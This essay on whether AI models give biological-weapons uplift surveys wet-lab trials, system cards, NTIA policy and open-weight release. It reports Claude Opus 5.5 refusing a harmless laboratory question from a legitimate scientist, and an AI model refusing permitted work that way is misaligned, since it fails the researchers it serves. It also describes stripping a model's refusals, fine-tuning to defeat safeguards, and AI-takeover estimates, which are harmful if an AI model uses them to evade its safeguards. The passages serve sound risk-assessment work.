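*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. Active Site had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the correct materials for this task, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so only they could have succeeded. Twelve of them produced the right DNA, a success rate of 41%. Measured against all 56 people,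 the rate was 21%, which had made the practical work seem to be the main obstacle.

The 29 may have been more capable to begin with, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed in the lab anyway. The reanalysis still matters for forecasts because AI companies can correct wrong advice more easily than novices can gain years of experience. The 2026 models that the team examined no longer made several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial with those models might find a larger benefit.

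SecureBio's researchers think people overestimate the practical barrier too. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish basic manual techniques from the judgement needed to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They say people can learn the techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while the judgement takes years. They argue that biosecurity should not rely on people lacking basic skills. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) likewise warn of false security, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. That case shows that a determined person can do difficult laboratory work, but making an explosive takes different skills from growing a virus.

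*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* makes the opposite case, arguing that assessments of AI overestimate the importance of explicit knowledge and underestimate both tacit knowledge and the difficulty of combining the stages of a weapons programme. Active Site's results partly support both views. Many novices learned to grow cells without a teacher, as Jia and colleagues would expect, but only nine of 153 completed all three core tasks. They also did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, which are some of the hardest parts of the work.

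### Trained biologists and newer models

People with scientific training can ask better questions and notice more errors, so they may benefit from a model before novices do. In April 2026, Anthropic reported trials with PhD-level biologists in the system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists who planned a virology protocol with the model's help scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of them produced a fully viable plan.

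*Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card, reports that protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the still earlier Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview did best, but Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, so small differences between such trials probably don't mean much. One critical failure could ruin a real attempt. A trained biologist might find and fix it in the laboratory, but a test of written plans cannot show how often that would happen.

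Anthropic has since become more worried. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts. These are the developer's overall assessments, based on many kinds of test, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled trial of the same question would be.

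Nobody appears to have published a controlled wet-lab trial of 2026 models, or one of any size with trained biologists. Studies of ordinary research give some idea of what newer models can do. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real biology projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best agents met only about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to apply it, though a novice would not know which hint to give.

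Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. Automation could change this. Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) describes AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. Its users need less practical skill, but experts built the laboratory, people prepared the chemicals, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells. Nobody has measured how much such a system would help a novice.

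### From closed models to open ones

The 2026 trials relied mainly on closed models, but their results are also relevant to open ones. Someone who downloads a model can remove its refusals, so a trial of a closed model without safeguards estimates what an equally capable open model would offer everyone. The Active Site trial and the expert half of OpenAI's trial are useful for this purpose. RAND's trial is less useful because refusals hindered its teams.

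Open models now trail closed ones by only a few months, so they are probably better than the models Active Site tested in mid-2025. If so, Active Site's modest result is out of date for open models too. But an open model with the same general ability could be worse at guiding a confused beginner, for instance if its developer had left biology out of the training data.

How much a release adds also depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work. In the on-screen study, about 90% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards, which supports 1a3orn's objection that hosted models would give much of the same help. But those participants were answering test questions, which look more innocent than an openly malicious request, and some companies have since tightened their safeguards.

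In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a small comparison from September 2026, a researcher asked several models a harmless but difficult laboratory question, and an expert colleague graded the reports. Claude Opus 5.5, the newest closed model in the comparison, refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85%, while the older Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. One question and one grader cannot establish that open models are better at biology, but in this case they answered a legitimate scientist's question when the newest closed model refused.

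## How the argument shaped decisions about open weights

Biological weapons became one of the main reasons for withholding model weights before any of the controlled trials had reported results. Policy researchers and the White House raised the danger in the autumn of 2023, when the public evidence consisted of forecasts, company statements and exercises without control groups. The US government later decided to monitor open models instead of restricting them, which left developers to decide whether to release their weights.

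### The GovAI paper and its citations

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to release, at least at first. Seger and several co-authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. The paper's list of dangerous abilities began with helping non-experts obtain known biological weapons. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess each model before release, including what it could do after fine-tuning, and to consider alternatives such as giving selected researchers access. They thought governments should enforce this where the stakes were high enough, for example through licences, fines or liability law.

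Seger and colleagues explained why AI models might not share open-source software's good record. Attackers can often find software bugs whether or not the code is public, and a patch usually fixes a bug completely and reaches users automatically. Flaws in a model are harder to repair, and a malicious user will not install the repaired version. Seger and colleagues therefore tentatively concluded that releasing highly capable models would help attackers more than defenders. The problem is probably worse in biology, because the closest thing to a patch for a new virus is a vaccine, which takes months to develop and distribute.

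1a3orn's essay *Propaganda or Science* began as a check of the citations on biological risk in Seger and colleagues' paper. It concludes that none of them is good evidence for keeping models closed. Seger and colleagues had written that GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful biochemical compounds. According to OpenAI, these compounds were publicly available online, so the example did not show that GPT-4 offered more than the internet. The paper also cited a tester who had used GPT-4 to order a new molecule, but the tester had connected GPT-4 to specialised chemistry tools, and the order was for something similar to a cancer drug. The scientific papers it cited were no stronger as evidence. One was the MIT classroom exercise, which had no comparison group using only the internet, and another described the risks as "still largely speculative".

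1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with the effective altruism movement, had funded much of this work. It had given at least $5 million to GovAI and about $1.4 million to SecureBio. 1a3orn wrote that the foundation might honestly have wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, and the studies happened to lack control groups, or it might have got the citations it wanted to support a ban it already favoured.

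An employee of another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy replied that the foundation almost never asked for specific work. A second commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute where Montague worked, and 1a3orn had used Montague's paper to argue that knowledge is not the main obstacle. 1a3orn accepted that a less deliberate explanation was reasonable. A common funder can influence which questions researchers study, but the missing control groups would be just as serious a flaw under any other funder.

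1a3orn had described the GovAI paper as a case for banning powerful open models. Commenters objected that the paper did not seek to ban any existing model, and they quoted a footnote in which Seger and colleagues say so. They also say there that they are making no prediction about the next generation of models, but elsewhere they call it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. Supporters of open models could reasonably wonder which models would be restricted. One commenter thought that the United States might well ban open models more capable than GPT-4 within two years because of biological risk, but it did not.

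### The executive order and the Commerce Department's answer

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, included a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons" (Federal Register, 2023). The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make such weapons. It also commissioned a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

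Another section of Biden's executive order said open weights could bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on the risks, the benefits and possible regulation, but he did not restrict open weights.

The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) handled the job and received 332 comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concludes that the evidence was not enough to show that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. The agency adopted the marginal-risk approach, comparing open models with closed models, search engines and open models already released. It stated that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with biological and similar weapons than the internet did.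 This claim was too strong, because the trials of January 2024 were too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if it crossed one. Action could include restricting weights, but only with significant evidence of risk. A central measure would be the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Officials could use that time to study the closed model and decide what to do.

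The plan depends on the government having enough time to act. The agency admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, and that evidence for a restriction might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model. But it also argued that a ban would make that evidence harder to collect, because outside researchers would have fewer models to study.

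### Testing for the worst case

A developer can collect some of this evidence by attacking its own model before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could not build a comparable model from scratch. In that role, they removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, including by searching the web.

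They then compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, in a version that also did not refuse requests. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It answered written questions very well but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four other tests, from SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 overall.

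OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss was also below that threshold. The company released the unaltered model in August 2025.

The second comparison was with open models that people could already download. With web access, the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on the SecureBio tests than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues had not given the Chinese models the same biological training, so the real difference in worst-case ability was probably smaller. They concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open models.

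This method is much better than checking how often a model refuses, because it tests what an attacker could turn the model into. But if every developer uses it, small increases can add up. Suppose ten companies in turn each release a model that scores 4 points higher than the last. Each can truthfully call its contribution small, yet open models will have gained 40 points. NTIA had warned against this reasoning in 2024, writing that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's High threshold avoids the problem if the company keeps to it and the tests can detect when a model has crossed it.

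The tests also scored only the models' answers to questions, and no novices tried to use those answers. The scores support OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss was no better than o3 on these measures, but concluding that neither model would meaningfully help a novice requires a judgement about what the scores mean.

OpenAI's test estimates the worst that a capable attacker could do with the tools of mid-2025, but someone who downloaded gpt-oss that August can combine it with any search tool, training method or data that appears later. For example, OpenAI used o3 to produce some of the training material for the test, and a future attacker could use a far better model. Better tools would make gpt-oss more dangerous than it was in the test, although attackers would by then probably prefer a newer open model.

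The same problem affects attempts to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning. Researchers usually test these defences against a fixed amount of training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports that every defence it examined became weaker when the training continued.

### Leaving biology out of the training data

OpenAI tried a mild version of the data filtering that Soice and colleagues had suggested, roughly halving the text from several biological datasets used to train gpt-oss. The reduction made no visible difference. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

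For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data they had tried to clear of everything relevant to biological threats. A program flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms. In the strictest version, the researchers deleted all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In a milder version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

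The filtered models did poorly on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats but did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. To test the models against attack, the researchers fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, equivalent to more than 2,000 long books. The models were still substantially resistant to learning the material. Defences added after training had failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

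This is the best evidence so far against the MIT paper's conclusion that releasing the weights defeats any safeguard. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. Supplying such information and also fine-tuning the model defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

The models were also small, with 6.9 billion weights against about 117 billion for gpt-oss-120b. Even the unfiltered one got only about half the multiple-choice questions right, compared with a quarter for guessing. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology that remained. A developer could release only the filtered model and offer a hosted model with the missing knowledge to virologists who would find the filtered one less useful.

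### Counting the deaths and the benefits

The estimate of about 100,000 expected deaths a year from releasing dangerous models, used earlier to price insurance, appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2025. The figures behind it do not obviously produce that total, because an added 0.1% annual chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people gives 30,000 expected deaths a year.

The author did not publish a calculation that accounts for the other 70,000, but mentioned several possible explanations. The added chance is somewhat more than 0.1%, some pandemics could kill far more people than COVID-19 did, and one widely reported attack might inspire others. The table shows how different assumptions lead to the same total.

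| Added chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| 0.33% | 30 million | about 100,000 |
| 0.2% | 50 million | 100,000 |
| 0.1%, plus 0.007% | 30 million, plus 1 billion | 100,000 |

In the last row, 70% of the expected deaths come from an event with a chance of about one in 14,000 a year. Nobody can measure a probability that small, and doubling or halving it changes the total by tens of thousands of deaths.

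The estimate also depends on the assumption that, without open models, the safeguards on closed ones would work well. If an amateur could get much the same help from a hosted model, the open model would be responsible for fewer of the deaths. One reader questioned the number of attackers, objecting that terrorists have many cheap ways to cause enormous damage and rarely use them. The author agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce such a low probability.

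The author valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that damage, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model only as a hosted service, and the author doubted that they would.

Yet the author thought releasing such models was probably worthwhile overall, because it could help prevent AI systems from one day taking control from humans. The author put the chance of such a takeover at about 30%, and expected this and other AI dangers to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. Open models let researchers outside the leading companies study how to prevent a takeover, and they show the public what AI can do. Since 20% of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, open models would make up for 100,000 deaths a year if they reduced the expected deaths from AI by one part in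 16,000 each year.

The calculation works only if open models reduce the danger at least slightly. The author conceded that they also help outsiders build more powerful AI, which could increase the danger. A commenter also doubted the benefit to research, finding little sign that safety researchers used DeepSeek's largest open models. Most seemed to use much smaller ones, which developers could release with less risk. The author replied that researchers did use some fairly large models and would use more. Because of this uncertainty, the author was unwilling to campaign for release, but also advised people worried about an AI takeover not to campaign against it.

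Many benefits of openness do not depend on any view about an AI takeover. NTIA credited open models with weakening the market power of a few large developers and helping organisations defend their computer systems. Seger and colleagues thought developers could provide some of the benefits in other ways, such as giving outside auditors special access. That might work for safety testing, but it is a poor substitute for independence because the company can withdraw the access.

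### Controlling materials instead

An attacker still needs physical materials, and governments can control those whichever model the attacker uses. The main proposal is to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. Screening would also work against people who had learned what they needed from a textbook or a closed model, and against users of open models that developers can no longer withdraw. The LessWrong author was prepared to accept the release of dangerous models, but wanted their developers to support better screening and filter virology out of the training data.

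Biden's 2023 order directed officials to write screening standards for DNA suppliers, and directed agencies that fund biological research to make their grant holders buy from suppliers that followed the standards. This gave suppliers a commercial reason to screen but did not require all of them to do so. One of the MIT authors complained in 2023 that suppliers screened inconsistently.

NTIA likewise suggested that controls on physical materials might be appropriate where an open model helped people make something dangerous. But screening is imperfect, as are a model's safeguards, and anyone who argues for relying on screening alone would have to show that it stops nearly everyone. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report from August that recommends nine measures together, including limits on access to materials, better detection of misuse and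 controls on the most sensitive biological data. The RAND report's lead author, Steph Guerra, said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

### Policy in late 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Another order directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under the old one if they conflicted with the new policy. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models and also called for stronger DNA screening.

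In mid-2026, Trump signed an order under which companies could give the government access to powerful models a month before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' summary, *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*. The order's stated concern was software vulnerabilities. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported that consultation between AI companies and the government was still voluntary in September and that calls for compulsory review were growing. They also cited a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI was meaningfully increasing the risk of biological weapons or would within two to three years.

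The European Union regulates the most powerful open models without banning them. Its AI Act exempts developers of open models from some paperwork unless a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice includes biological weapons among those risks.

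China has warned in its official AI safety framework since 2024 that AI could make biological weapons easier for non-experts to develop, but it has embraced open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that researchers believed this was narrowing China's gap with the United States. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so a US ban on open weights would not remove them from circulation.

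Public biological testing of these models has not kept up with their development. OpenAI's 2025 study included DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, but did not try to find out how dangerous they could be. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a biosecurity study of 32 models, covers several from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, but Moonshot and DeepSeek have since replaced those two with more capable models. Nobody appears to have published a test of the newest Chinese models as thorough as the one OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

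The Commerce Department's plan depends on the delay before open models catch up with closed ones, and that delay has become short. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to trail closed ones by six to twelve months, but the average on Epoch AI's index has been four months since January 2026. If that average also held for biology, an open model matching Mythos 5, which Anthropic had warned about in June, would have been due in October.
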